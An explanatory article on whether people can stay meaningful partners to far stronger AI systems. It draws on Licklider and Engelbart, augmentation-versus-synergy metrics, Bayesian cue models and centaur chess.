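# Human-AI collaboration at superintelligent levels: can people remain meaningful partners in decisions and creative work?

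## What a human-AI partnership is, and what would count as keeping it

Human-AI collaboration is work in which a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system both help make a decision or produce something, as when a radiologist reads a scan that a program has also analyzed, or a novelist drafts a chapter with a chatbot. The hope that such pairs would outdo people working alone dates from around 1960 and rested on the assumption that people and machines would be good at different things. That assumption looks weaker now, because AI systems already do better than any person in some fields, and several companies are trying to build systems that would do better in nearly all of them. If they succeed, it is unclear what the person would contribute, or whether the arrangement could still be called a partnership.

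### Superintelligence and superhuman skill

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. Bostrom left open what the intellect would run on and whether it would be conscious. He ruled out companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they perform worse than a single brain in many fields, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The definition covers only ability, so it doesn't specify whether a superintelligence would follow instructions or how easily, if at all, people could follow its reasoning.

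Superhuman skill at one task is a much weaker condition than superintelligence. A chess engine can beat every grandmaster but can't draft a contract. How far a machine can surpass people also depends on how much room the task leaves above human performance. A careful adult already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so even a superintelligent machine can't play it better.

No AI system of 2026 meets Bostrom's definition, and the abilities of existing systems are uneven. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, says they are superhuman at particular parts of science: searching more information than a person could, carrying out formally verified deductions when connected to proof software, keeping track of probabilities over very large sets of hypotheses, and running simulations without tiring. King thinks human scientists remain better at physical grounding, flexibility, the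 tacit side of experimental work, social intelligence, moral responsibility, and telling important questions from merely tractable ones. He holds this view even though he led the work on Adam, a robot that chose and ran its own experiments on yeast genes, and thinks progress towards automating Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050 is ahead of schedule. His list of human strengths is one expert's judgement, not a measurement. Moral responsibility also differs from the other items on the list, which are skills a machine might acquire, because it has more to do with who answers for the result.

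### The partnership ideal, 1960 to 1965

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider gave the classic statement of the ideal in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He took the term "symbiosis" from biology, where the fig tree depends on one insect for pollination and the insect's larva depends on the tree for food. In 1957 he had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He thought computers could take over that work. People would set the goals, propose the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and step in when something happened that no program had been written to handle.

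Licklider, an early enthusiast for this partnership, did not expect it to last for ever. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", he wrote, and he was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". He expected "a fairly long interim" in between, when people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980, which by his reckoning left five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it. He added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

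Licklider also described how such a partnership could go wrong. In some large computer centres of the 1950s, engineers had aimed for full automation and fallen short. The remaining operators did whatever could not feasibly be automated and were "there more to help than to be helped". He suggested calling such systems "humanly extended machines" and did not consider them symbiotic, even though they still involved people.

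Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart set out a research programme with a different emphasis. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defined its goal as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, "to gain comprehension to suit his particular needs", and to derive solutions. His example is an architect at a screen, working with a computer that Engelbart calls the "clerk". The architect enters slab thicknesses and wall heights, moves the whole structure five feet, and asks for views from the road. The computer calculates that one window will throw glare onto the roadway between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect could hardly have found that unaided, but he understands it at once and decides what to do about it.

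Engelbart treated a human and the language, artifacts and methodology in which that person is trained as a single system, which he called H-LAM/T. He argued that any amplified intelligence belonged to this system and that the person's native intelligence stayed the same. His goal included comprehension, so a machine that gave correct answers its user could not follow would have met only part of it.

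*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces a present-day dispute to these two texts. One camp, which Tong traces to Licklider, wants AI to be a teammate. The other, which Tong traces to Engelbart, wants AI to be a "supertool" that combines high levels of automation and human control. Its best-known advocate is the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. The contrast is useful, but the person was the senior partner in both visions, and Tong goes too far in calling Licklider's partnership "co-equal". Licklider did compare the interaction he wanted to thinking with a colleague, but he reserved the "leading" contributions for people and gave the computer "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching.

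The British mathematician I. J. Good (1962) asked in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* what would happen once that seniority had no basis in ability. He imagined handing the hardest problems of science to machines, which he guessed would happen in 1978, and wrote that "human scientists might have to take a back seat" at that point. The editor objected in a note that people might keep an advantage in some very difficult fields, because they could draw clues from experiences that do not translate into machine language. Good remarked in an endnote that people would tend to credit a machine with a judgement when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision.

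His best-known statement came in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and the intelligence of man "would be left far behind". It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Very little of Licklider's division of labour survives in this picture, because people no longer supply the ideas and, if they keep control at all, do so by following the machine's advice.

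### Augmentation and synergy

Researchers now use two standards for whether a person and an AI system work well together, and the difference between them matters more as the AI improves. Augmentation means that the person with the AI does better than the same person without it. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, means that the pair does better than the person alone and also better than the AI alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) puts this in terms of probabilities. Write H for the person's own answer, A for the AI's, F for the final answer of the pair and X for the correct one. Augmentation requires

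Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X),

and synergy requires in addition

Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X).

Suppose a radiologist and an AI, each working alone, judge whether each of 100 scans shows a tumour. She gets 80 right and the AI gets 90 right. If she is right on 6 of the 10 scans the AI gets wrong, she must be wrong on 16 of the 90 it gets right. They therefore disagree on 22 scans, and their joint score depends on how she settles those.

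- **Augmentation without synergy.** She overrules the AI on 11 scans, correctly on 3 and mistakenly on 8. The pair scores 90 + 3 − 8 = 85, which beats her 80 and falls short of the AI's 90.
- **Synergy.** She overrules the AI on 6 scans, correctly on 5 and mistakenly on 1. The pair scores 90 + 5 − 1 = 94, which beats both.

A third way to use the AI is to copy its answer every time. She would then score 90, well above the 80 she scores alone, which meets the definition of augmentation even though she added nothing. The better the AI, the more augmentation a person can get by deferring to it, and the less useful augmentation is as a measure of what the person contributed. We can tell whether she helped only by comparing their joint score with the AI's score alone.

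In experiments, AI commonly improves people's performance (augmentation), but it is uncommon for the combination to outperform both the person and the AI working alone (synergy). *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis, statistically pools 1,955 comparisons between people working with AI and people working alone. On average, the people with AI did better by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse on average than the better of the two. Results varied widely between studies, so neither average is a reliable forecast for a particular task.

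Both standards have limits. Some outcomes have no meaningful AI-alone score to compare with. If the outcome is how much students learn with an AI tutor, for example, the tutor has no score without the students. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) points out in a review of chess research that an improvement in such cases can establish augmentation but is not evidence of synergy. The probabilities above also presuppose a correct answer X that somebody fixed in advance. In the example, a person decided to look for tumours. A novel or a city budget has no such answer, and part of what a person brings to either is a view of what would make it good.

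### Contribution, understanding, authority

People who ask if the partnership can last may have any of three tests in mind. A person passes the test of *contribution* if their involvement makes the result better than the AI would have made it alone. They pass the test of *understanding* if they grasp why the result is right, and the test of *authority* if they decide what is done. Licklider's scientist and Engelbart's architect pass all three, which is perhaps why neither author needed to distinguish them.

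In ordinary working life, people often make the decisions on a project, improve it or understand it without doing all three. A client who commissions a bridge decides where it goes, how much to spend and whether to build it at all, but may not understand the structural calculations. A junior analyst at a bank finds a spreadsheet error that would have ruined a deal, but has no say in whether the deal goes ahead. An engineering student who works through the finished bridge design may understand it completely without having improved or approved it. People don't generally find any of these positions degrading in itself, though few would call the student a partner in the bridge project.

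Whether the partnership survives therefore depends on which test is used. If the test is contribution, the partnership in a given task ends when the AI does as well alone as with human help, which Licklider more or less expected to happen. People could still understand the AI's work after that, since they can often follow an argument they could never have found. They could keep authority even if they no longer contributed or understood, because a legislature or a hospital can require a human signature however good the AI becomes.

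The client's authority over the bridge is supported by independent checks. Other engineers can review the calculations, an inspector can refuse a permit, and a court can hold someone liable if the bridge falls. All of these checks depend on people who understand the work about as well as the engineer does; a judge who knows no engineering relies on expert witnesses who do. People who are relaxed about superintelligence tend to use examples like the client's to argue that everyone already depends on experts and remains in charge. But if an AI system designed a bridge on principles that no human engineer could follow, the independent checks would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from other machines, even though the client could still approve or reject the design. How much authority is worth without understanding is probably the hardest question in the subject.

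Contribution without authority can also go badly, as in what Licklider called humanly extended machines. These systems would not have run without their operators, but the operators had no part in setting the goals.

### Why the evidence is indirect

No superintelligence exists, so researchers can only study situations that resemble working with one in some respect.

Mathematical theory covers the widest range of cases, because a model can include an AI of any ability, even one that hasn't been built. For example, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a condition for a person and an AI to make smaller errors together than either would alone. As the AI improves, it must become strong enough to help the person before it becomes strong enough to replace them. Such results are only as reliable as their assumptions about how people weigh an AI's output against their own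 judgment.

Games such as chess, where engines are far better than any human player, offer real cases of extreme superiority. Chess also has a long record of "centaurs", teams of a person and an engine. Any position can be given to the person, the engine or the pair, which makes augmentation and synergy easy to tell apart. But chess has fixed rules and an undisputed definition of winning, so it can't show what a person adds by choosing the goal.

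Controlled experiments come closer to ordinary decisions, but the AI systems they use are often only somewhat better than the participants, and sometimes worse. A related group of experiments tests whether people can judge work they could not have produced, which bears on understanding more than on contribution. AI systems now do much of the work in some fields, including software and, since the AI-assisted proofs of 2026, parts of mathematics. Evidence from these fields involves real stakes and current systems, but the comparisons are messier. Researchers have run some randomised trials with working programmers, but much of the evidence comes from ordinary use, where nobody controls who works with AI and the tools change within months.

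None of this can settle who ought to have the final say. An experiment might show that a panel of doctors who can overrule a machine makes worse decisions than the machine would alone, and a patient could accept that finding and still want the doctors to decide. Whether that preference is reasonable is a question for moral and political philosophy, where people were debating rule by experts long before computers existed.

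## When a weaker partner improves a joint decision, in theory

An adviser who is less reliable than the person they advise can still be worth consulting, because they may know something that person doesn't. People might help a superintelligent system in the same way. That would depend on what they know that the system doesn't, and on how well the joint decision combines both sets of knowledge. Mathematical models make these two conditions precise.

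### Evidence as a pool of cues

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, by researchers at MIT and Northwestern University, treats all the evidence on a question as a pool of separate cues. Suppose a doctor and an AI system are estimating how long a patient will take to recover. The cues might include a blood test and the way the patient walks. Each cue points to the right answer with some random error, and the errors are unrelated to each other. The doctor has some of the cues, the AI has others, and each averages the ones they have.

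The model measures the quality of an estimate by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. An estimate with precision 2 has an average squared error of 1/2. The precisions of unrelated cues add up, so twice as many cues give twice the precision. A better AI, in this model, is one with more cues. The doctor's precision is τH, the AI's is τA, and τ0 is the precision of the prior, which is the guess anyone would make before learning about this patient. The doctor combines her cues with the prior, so her loss when she works alone (her average squared error) is 1/(τ0 + τH).

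Information overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the doctor already has. If the AI has eight cues and she has two of them, λ is 0.25. The overlap should stay roughly constant as AI systems improve within one field, because an AI that draws more cues at random from the same pool will keep drawing about the same share of cues she already has. A new source of data, such as a camera in the consulting room, would change the overlap.

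The doctor hears the AI's estimate and then settles on her own. The benefit she gets splits into two parts:

loss of doctor alone − loss of doctor with AI = value of the AI's new information − cost of misusing it.

The value of the new information is how much the decision-maker would improve by combining the two estimates perfectly. The loss from misuse is how much worse she does by combining them imperfectly instead. If the loss is larger than the value, the advice makes her decisions worse. The effect of advice can be split this way for squared error and a family of related measures.

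A partner's accuracy does not determine how much new information it adds. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has a certain disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of healthy people. A flag from either one means only a 6.5 per cent chance of disease, which is probably too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient and their errors are unrelated, the chance rises to 83.1 per cent. By contrast, an AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert may be very accurate and still add almost nothing to what she knows.

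The form of misuse in the model is correlation neglect, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. The assumption has experimental support, notably from work by Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann. A doctor who neglects correlation weights the prior, her own cues and the AI's estimate by their precisions, as if the three were unrelated. With T = τ0 + τH + τA, the weights are τ0/T, τH/T and τA/T. Each source adds its squared weight times its error variance to her loss. The three contributions are τ0/T², τH/T² and τA/T², which come to 1/T. But the cues she shares with the AI also make their errors move together, and this adds twice the product of the two weights times the covariance of the errors, which is λ/τH:

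2 × (τH/T) × (τA/T) × (λ/τH) = 2λτA/T².

Her loss is therefore (T + 2λτA)/T².

### A worked example

In this example, τ0 = 1, τH = 1, λ = 0.25, and every cue has a precision of 0.25, so the doctor has four cues. The table gives the average squared error for an AI with eight cues and for one with sixteen.

| Who decides | AI with 8 cues (τA = 2) | AI with 16 cues (τA = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 0.500 | 0.500 |
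| AI alone | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| Doctor with AI, neglecting correlation | 0.313 | 0.222 |
| Doctor with AI, combining perfectly | 0.304 | 0.200 |

The eight-cue AI is twice as precise as the doctor, but she still improves on it. She already has two of its cues and counts them twice, so she gives her own estimate a weight of 25 per cent when the best weight would be about 17 per cent. The mistake makes little difference (0.313 against 0.304), and the pair still achieves synergy.

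With sixteen cues, the AI has everything the doctor has, because a quarter of sixteen is four. The best weight for her own estimate is now zero, but she gives it one-sixth and does worse than the AI would without her. The advice still reduces her loss from 0.500 to 0.222, so this is augmentation without synergy. The AI alone starts to beat the assisted doctor at a precision of about 2.56, or just over ten cues.

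"Combining perfectly" in the table means making the best use of two averages. If the doctor could inspect the eight-cue AI's evidence item by item, she could drop the duplicates and pool the ten distinct cues, reducing her loss to 0.286. Seeing the evidence behind an AI's estimate can therefore improve a decision even when the AI reports its estimate honestly and the doctor knows how reliable it is.

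Higher overlap leaves less room for synergy. Once the doctor already has more than half of the AI's cues, a weak AI does harm. At λ = 0.6, an AI with a precision of 0.2 raises her loss slightly, from 0.500 to 0.504, because she mistakes evidence she already had for confirmation. At that overlap, synergy appears only when the AI's precision is between 0.4 and about 1.2. At λ = 0.75 and above, with these values for the prior and the doctor, synergy never appears, and as the AI improves, the best arrangement switches directly from the doctor alone to the AI alone.

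### How a contribution ends, and what can preserve it

In the example, a person might stop improving the result for two reasons. The AI may come to have all the person's evidence, in which case even perfect judgement adds nothing. Or the person may have something to add but misuse the advice so badly that the AI would do better alone. Training people, or giving them an interface that separates what is new to them from what they already know, can correct only the misuse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* also suggests training AI systems to predict what people miss, so that the advice itself overlaps less with what they already know.

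Some evidence may remain out of the AI's reach, as the paper's own account of the cue pool allows. If so, the paper's description of automation as unavoidable unless AI stops improving or people get better at using it is too strong. Suppose the AI cannot observe two of the doctor's four cues. A sixteen-cue AI then shares only two cues with her, and λ is 0.125. The loss is 0.200 for the AI alone, 0.194 with a doctor who neglects correlation, and 0.190 with a doctor who combines perfectly. The model's formulas imply that even a doctor who neglects correlation keeps helping, however strong the AI becomes, as long as it has no more than half of her evidence.

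In this model she always contributes something, but as the AI gains cues, her contribution may become too small to justify the appointment. If the AI has 160 cues, still including only two of hers, its loss is 0.0244 alone and 0.0242 when perfectly combined with her judgment.

That shrinkage follows partly from assuming that all cues count equally, which real cues don't. The psychologist Paul Meehl drew attention to what researchers now call "broken leg" cases, after the example of a formula that predicts a man's trips to the cinema but doesn't account for the leg he has just broken. One such fact can outweigh all the other cues. A superintelligent system with enough sensors would probably detect the broken leg, but it may have to ask people for other facts, such as what a patient is willing to put up with, and then the patient is still supplying evidence.

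The model also leaves out an important part of superintelligence, the ability to reason better from the same cues. Its AI is better only because it has more cues. Two chess players see the same board, yet one may find a winning line that the other misses. We could count each calculated line as a cue, but then the stronger player could find every cue, and the weaker player would have little to add.

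### Two stated probabilities are not enough

The doctor in the cue model knows how reliable both estimates are and is wrong only about their independence. People often have much less information, perhaps just their own sense of the odds and a percentage on a screen. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) studied fixed rules for combining two such probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. They assumed that both parties are calibrated, meaning that when either gives a 70 per cent chance of yes, the answer is yes 70 per cent of the time. Even so, they proved that a rule guaranteed never to do worse than the *less* accurate party must, with one narrow exception, follow the same party every time.

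A sensible rule for combining two judgments can do worse than either judge alone. For example, a radiologist and an AI read ten scans, eight with a tumour and two without.

- **The radiologist** can't tell the two clean scans from one of the tumours. She gives all three a 33 per cent chance, answers "no tumour" and gets two of them right. She is certain, and right, about the other seven, so she scores 9.
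- **The AI** can't tell the two clean scans from those other seven tumours. It gives all nine a 78 per cent chance, answers "tumour" and gets seven of them right. It is certain, and right, about the remaining one, so it scores 8.

On the two clean scans, the average of 33 and 78 per cent is about 56 per cent, so averaging gives the answer "tumour" and is wrong both times. Trusting whoever is more confident gives the same answer. Either rule scores 8 out of 10. If the radiologist and the AI swap roles on ten more scans, each of them gets 17 out of 20, and either rule gets 16.

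Switching to "no tumour" whenever this pair of numbers comes up would work on these scans, but the new rule would fail on a different set of cases. Nobody can tell from the two probabilities alone how they behave together. In this example, there is no tumour whenever one party gives 33 per cent and the other 78, and a record of past cases would reveal that pattern. Some machine-learning methods use such records to learn who does better on each kind of case, and pass each case to that party. Independent judgement can also help. In Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of jurors does better than any one of them if each is right more often than not and they judge independently. But people and AI systems that learned from the same books and records can't be assumed to judge independently.

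The exception in the theorem is certainty. It is always safe to follow a calibrated person who is completely certain, so a pair can let the AI decide everything except the cases in which the person is sure it has gone wrong. Being 95 per cent sure isn't enough, because someone can be right in 95 per cent of the cases where they feel that sure and still be wrong in most of those where the AI disagrees. This leaves a weaker partner with the real but narrow job of catching obvious errors, such as a scan filed under another patient's name. The person's certainty also has to be justified, and people are often certain of things that are false.

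The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't imply that most pairs do badly. It also depends on scoring each answer as right or wrong. Peng and colleagues note that under squared error, averaging the two probabilities never does worse than the weaker party, though this doesn't guarantee that the average beats the stronger one.

### When to overrule a better judge

A person who can look at the case itself isn't bound to a fixed rule. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* considers a pair in which the AI is more accurate overall and the answer never changes when the person and the AI agree. It shows that the pair achieves synergy exactly when the AI is wrong more often than right in the cases where the person overrules it.

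This condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 per cent of an AI's mistakes and wrongly overrules 5 per cent of its correct answers. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, then in 1,000 cases she corrects 80 mistakes and overrules 45 correct answers. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, she corrects 8 mistakes and overrules about 50 correct answers. Her skill hasn't changed, but there are far fewer mistakes to catch and slightly more correct answers to overrule. To break even with the better AI, she could wrongly overrule only about 0.8 per cent of its correct answers.

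The same paper checks its condition against seven sets of clinical data, in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Synergy appeared in three sets, and in all three the doctors working alone were slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and the pair never beat it. In a study of knee scans, for example, doctors kept their own answer 440 times when the AI disagreed, and were right in 202 of those cases (46%).

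The paper calls this pattern a "dominance trap" and suggests that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. That may be true, but a better AI also leaves fewer mistakes to correct, and the data can't separate the two explanations. Several of the AI systems were simulations, and the differences in accuracy were modest. Still, the results fit the wider experimental record, in which synergy is uncommon.

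### Whether people and AI systems make the same mistakes

All of these results depend on how the two parties' errors are related. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who doesn't know how good the AI is, a common situation in research. A scientist can easily ask a language model to predict the results of a hundred experiments and compare its predictions with her own, but she has to run the experiments to find out which predictions were right. Byun and Wilder ask when she can be sure of gaining something from the model's predictions, whatever the model's true quality within the range she considers possible.

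She can be sure if two things hold. The AI's predictions must track the truth at least a little, and its errors must not be positively correlated with hers. Negative correlation is better still, since the AI then tends to guess too low when she guesses too high. If the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed gain requires

γ < δ × (the share of the variation in her estimates that is error),

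where γ is the largest covariance she allows between the two sets of errors, and δ is the smallest she allows between the AI's predictions and the truth. Suppose half of the variation in a novice's estimates is error, and a tenth of an expert's. With the same AI, the novice can tolerate five times as much shared error as the expert. When errors do overlap, the people who can safely rely on the AI are mostly those with less to contribute. Byun and Wilder interpret this as a movement towards automation.

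The condition is hard to meet even in the cue model. Cues that the doctor and the AI share push their errors in the same direction, and cues they don't share leave their errors unrelated. Their errors therefore can't be negatively correlated, and the best case is that they share no cues.

The same study compared human predictions with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two models from 2025. It used 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and predictions for 43 social science experiments. Human and AI errors were positively correlated, at 0.963 for the forecasts and 0.216 for the experiments. The researchers then tried prompts meant to make the AI's errors differ, such as asking it to reason against the obvious view. Only one of 12 attempts, on the social science experiments, turned the correlation negative. In that case, the safe way of combining predictions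 had an error about 6 per cent lower than the best human-only estimate.

The figure of 0.963 needs some caution. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, two forecasters who always forecast close to 50 per cent will have almost identical errors on yes-or-no questions, even if they used entirely different evidence. The much lower figure for the experiments suggests that the overlap varies considerably between tasks. The study also compares the pair only with the person alone, so it tests for augmentation but not synergy.

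### Dividing tasks instead of sharing them

So far the person and the AI have worked on the same question, but they can also divide the work. The economic principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain trade between countries, gives a different reason to think that a weaker partner stays useful. Even if one party is better at everything, both can gain when the stronger party does the work where its advantage is greatest and the weaker party does the work where its disadvantage is smallest.

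Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce either 1,000 diagnoses or 100 letters to patients, while a doctor can produce either two diagnoses or two letters. The AI gives up ten diagnoses for each letter it writes, and the doctor gives up one. If she spends an hour writing two letters, she saves the AI 72 seconds, in which it can make 20 diagnoses. She gives up two, so the hospital gets 18 more diagnoses and the same number of letters, even though the AI is far faster at both tasks.

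The argument depends on the AI's time being scarce. That would still be true of a superintelligence, because any system has limited computing power and could use it for something else. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin describe the usual comparison, that people would be to a superintelligence as ants are to people. They also describe the reply that even ants might have something worth exchanging, because the stronger party's time has other uses.

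But comparative advantage shows only that there can be a gain before subtracting the time and money spent on involving the person. If the AI needs more than 72 seconds to brief the doctor and check her letters, the exchange results in fewer diagnoses overall. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster at both tasks, her hour of work saves it less than a second. She still reads at the same speed, and any delay while the AI waits for her now means a hundred times as many lost diagnoses. The hospital must also pay her.

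Research on human-AI teams often ignores this problem too. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that the standard test of synergy counts any improvement, however small, and leaves out the time, training and attention needed to get it. They want researchers to look for *efficient* complementarity instead. Where human review is already the slow step, a human-AI pair could be slightly more accurate than the AI alone and still not be worth the wait.

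Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what comparative advantage would mean for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with computing power, or "compute". In the set-up on Restrepo's slides, the amount done of each kind of work is

human labour + compute/α,

where α is the amount of compute that replaces one unit of labour. He then distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from "supplementary" work, which isn't. As compute expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, but it may leave some supplementary work entirely to people.

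People keep that work because the compute needed to replace them is more valuable elsewhere. Their wages approach the value of that compute. For example, an employer would pay a translator no more than the value of the compute needed to do her job. If a better program halved the compute needed, that limit would also halve unless compute became more valuable. As output keeps growing with compute, labour's share of national income approaches zero. Restrepo gives reducing existential risks as an example of the bottleneck work that might use the compute (Fortune, 2026).

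This is a more careful defence of human work than the ant comparison, but it gives little support for partnership. The formula adds human work to AI work with no term for the effort of coordinating them, so we can't use it to work out when working together would be worthwhile. And the tasks left to people are those that aren't essential for growth, though they can still be essential to a good life, for the people who do them or for those who benefit. Licklider expected computers to take over the routine work so that people could concentrate on goals and judgements, whereas in Restrepo's economy people may keep their jobs because the machines are used for more important work.

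## Chess and Go, where machines are far stronger

Chess programs beat people by reasoning better from the same position, which is the case the cue model leaves out. By about 2005, no human player could seriously challenge the best programs. People had already begun entering competitions with programs as partners, and some still do.

### Advanced and freestyle chess

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer during the game but chooses the moves. In the first such match, in León in June 1998, he and Veselin Topalov drew 3–3. A month earlier, without computers, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess. Kasparov was better at calculating than Topalov, but that mattered much less once both had a computer to calculate for them.

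Freestyle chess removed the remaining restrictions, letting teams include any number of people and computers. A series of eight online tournaments from 2005 to 2008 offered substantial prizes. Two American amateurs, playing as ZackS with three computers, won the first against a field that included grandmasters with engines. Kasparov later argued that the winners' method had mattered more than the strength of the players or the machines. He thought weak players with a good enough method for working with computers could beat both a powerful computer alone and a grandmaster who used one less well.

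One tournament is weak evidence for a general claim about method. The other seven support the claim somewhat, since Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, won two of them and presumably understood its weaknesses better than most. But an entry built around Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine, won the second tournament, which suggests that raw computing power mattered too.

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan made a more systematic comparison in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, using 850 performances by centaurs from the eight tournaments and 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. About half of the engine performances came from computer championships, and the rest from long test matches between engines. He used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves. If centaurs and engines had played equally well, centaurs should have taken about half the top places.

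- **Agreement with Stockfish.** Ranked by how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, centaurs took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100.
- **Average error.** Ranked by how much worse their moves were, in Stockfish's estimate, than the moves it preferred, centaurs took slightly less than half of the top places.

Regan traces the second result to the test matches, whose engines had especially low average error. Those engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, while the freestyle tournaments allowed 60 to 90 minutes for a whole game, plus a few seconds per move. The extra thinking time may explain some of the engines' success.

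An earlier version of the study had used Rybka 3 as the judge, and many of the centaurs had played with older versions of Rybka. They might have scored well because those versions tended to choose the same moves as Rybka 3. Using Stockfish reduced that problem, but a good human move that Stockfish evaluated wrongly would still count as an error. Regan also couldn't compare teams and engines on equal hardware. His results are mild evidence that centaurs had an advantage over engines up to 2008, and engines have become much stronger since. At a freestyle tournament in 2017, an engine entered as Zor came first and the best centaur came third.

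### The centaur in correspondence chess

People have kept working with engines longest in correspondence chess, where a player has about five days per move. The rules of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allow engines but require players to decide their own moves.

In *Talking modern correspondence chess*, Nastasio (2018) interviewed Wolff Morrow, then ranked ninth in the United States, about how he plays correspondence chess with an engine. Morrow lists possible moves in a notepad, grouped by piece. He plays the engine's suggestions forward, judges the resulting positions, goes back for alternatives, and has the engine analyze moves that it hadn't suggested and he hadn't considered. He doesn't always choose the move the engine rates highest. Morrow, who was still using a computer he had owned since 2008, thought a player who simply copied a powerful engine could reach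 a fairly good rating but not the top.

Skill at chess may be a small part of what people contributed in freestyle tournaments. A reader commenting on the interview claimed that Anson Williams, who won one of the tournaments, had a rating of about 1600, which is ordinary for a club player. If so, people like Williams contributed something closer to research than to chess.

Morrow also expected this kind of contribution to disappear. Players were preparing so thoroughly that he thought they could soon choose safe openings and never lose. Losses were already becoming rarer in world championship finals, according to figures compiled by CCLA, an American correspondence chess league.

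| Final | Years | Draws | Games with a winner | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | 49 | 83 | 37% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 74 | 62 | 54% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 101 | 35 | 74% |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 123 | 13 | 90% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 127 | 9 | 93% |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 121 | 15 | 89% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 119 | 17 | 88% |

Correspondence chess champions now need very few wins. ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* lists six wins in 16 games for the champion, Marjan Šemrl, and its *World Championship 29 Final* lists three for Aleksandr Dronov. The small recovery in wins in the 32nd final is misleading, because one player, Steffen Bock, lost 13 of the 17 games that had a winner. The other sixteen players drew 116 of their 120 games with each other.

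### What the 32nd champion thought he added

The American Jon Edwards won that final on a tiebreak, with two wins and 14 draws. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) denies that the best computer simply won. He uses examples to make the most detailed case that a person can still help an engine far stronger than any human player.

The clearest example comes from an earlier tournament, in Edwards's 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. An engine can't examine every continuation to the end, so it spends less computation on those that look bad early. Even after days of analysis, engines rated a bishop move on move 12 as bad because it appeared to lose a knight. But if Black won the knight, White could sacrifice the bishop on move 16 and win by force. Edwards had written a book about that type of sacrifice. He played out the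 moves through the sacrifice on his computer and had the engine analyse the resulting position, which it then evaluated as winning for White.

Edwards helped here by directing the engine's search, though he didn't calculate better than the engine or have any facts about the position that it lacked. This kind of help is possible whenever there are too many options for the stronger partner to search them all, as there are in most serious problems. But an engine that searches more widely, or judges unpromising positions better, won't need the hint.

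In another game, against Arild Haugen, Edwards used evidence that wasn't on the board. Engines preferred one ninth move, but he chose another because he knew how Haugen had answered it in the past and had prepared a reply. This was a "broken leg" case in Meehl's sense, though an engine that took account of Haugen's earlier games might have made the same choice.

Edwards was proudest of his long-term planning. In his game against Sergey Osipov in the final, he saw that he could probably win if Black's pawn on one side of the board advanced far enough, and he spent 37 moves manoeuvring until Osipov moved it. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which under the rules allows the opponent to claim a draw. Edwards had to try something else, and the game was drawn after 119 moves. His plan may well have been beyond the engines of the time, as he says,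 but it didn't change the result.

Neither of his two wins in the final is good evidence of his contribution. One came from a clerical error, by his own account, and the other seems to have come from an opponent dropping out. Bock was one of the two players he beat, and a contributor to the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* checked a couple of Bock's losses with Stockfish and found that the final positions were even.

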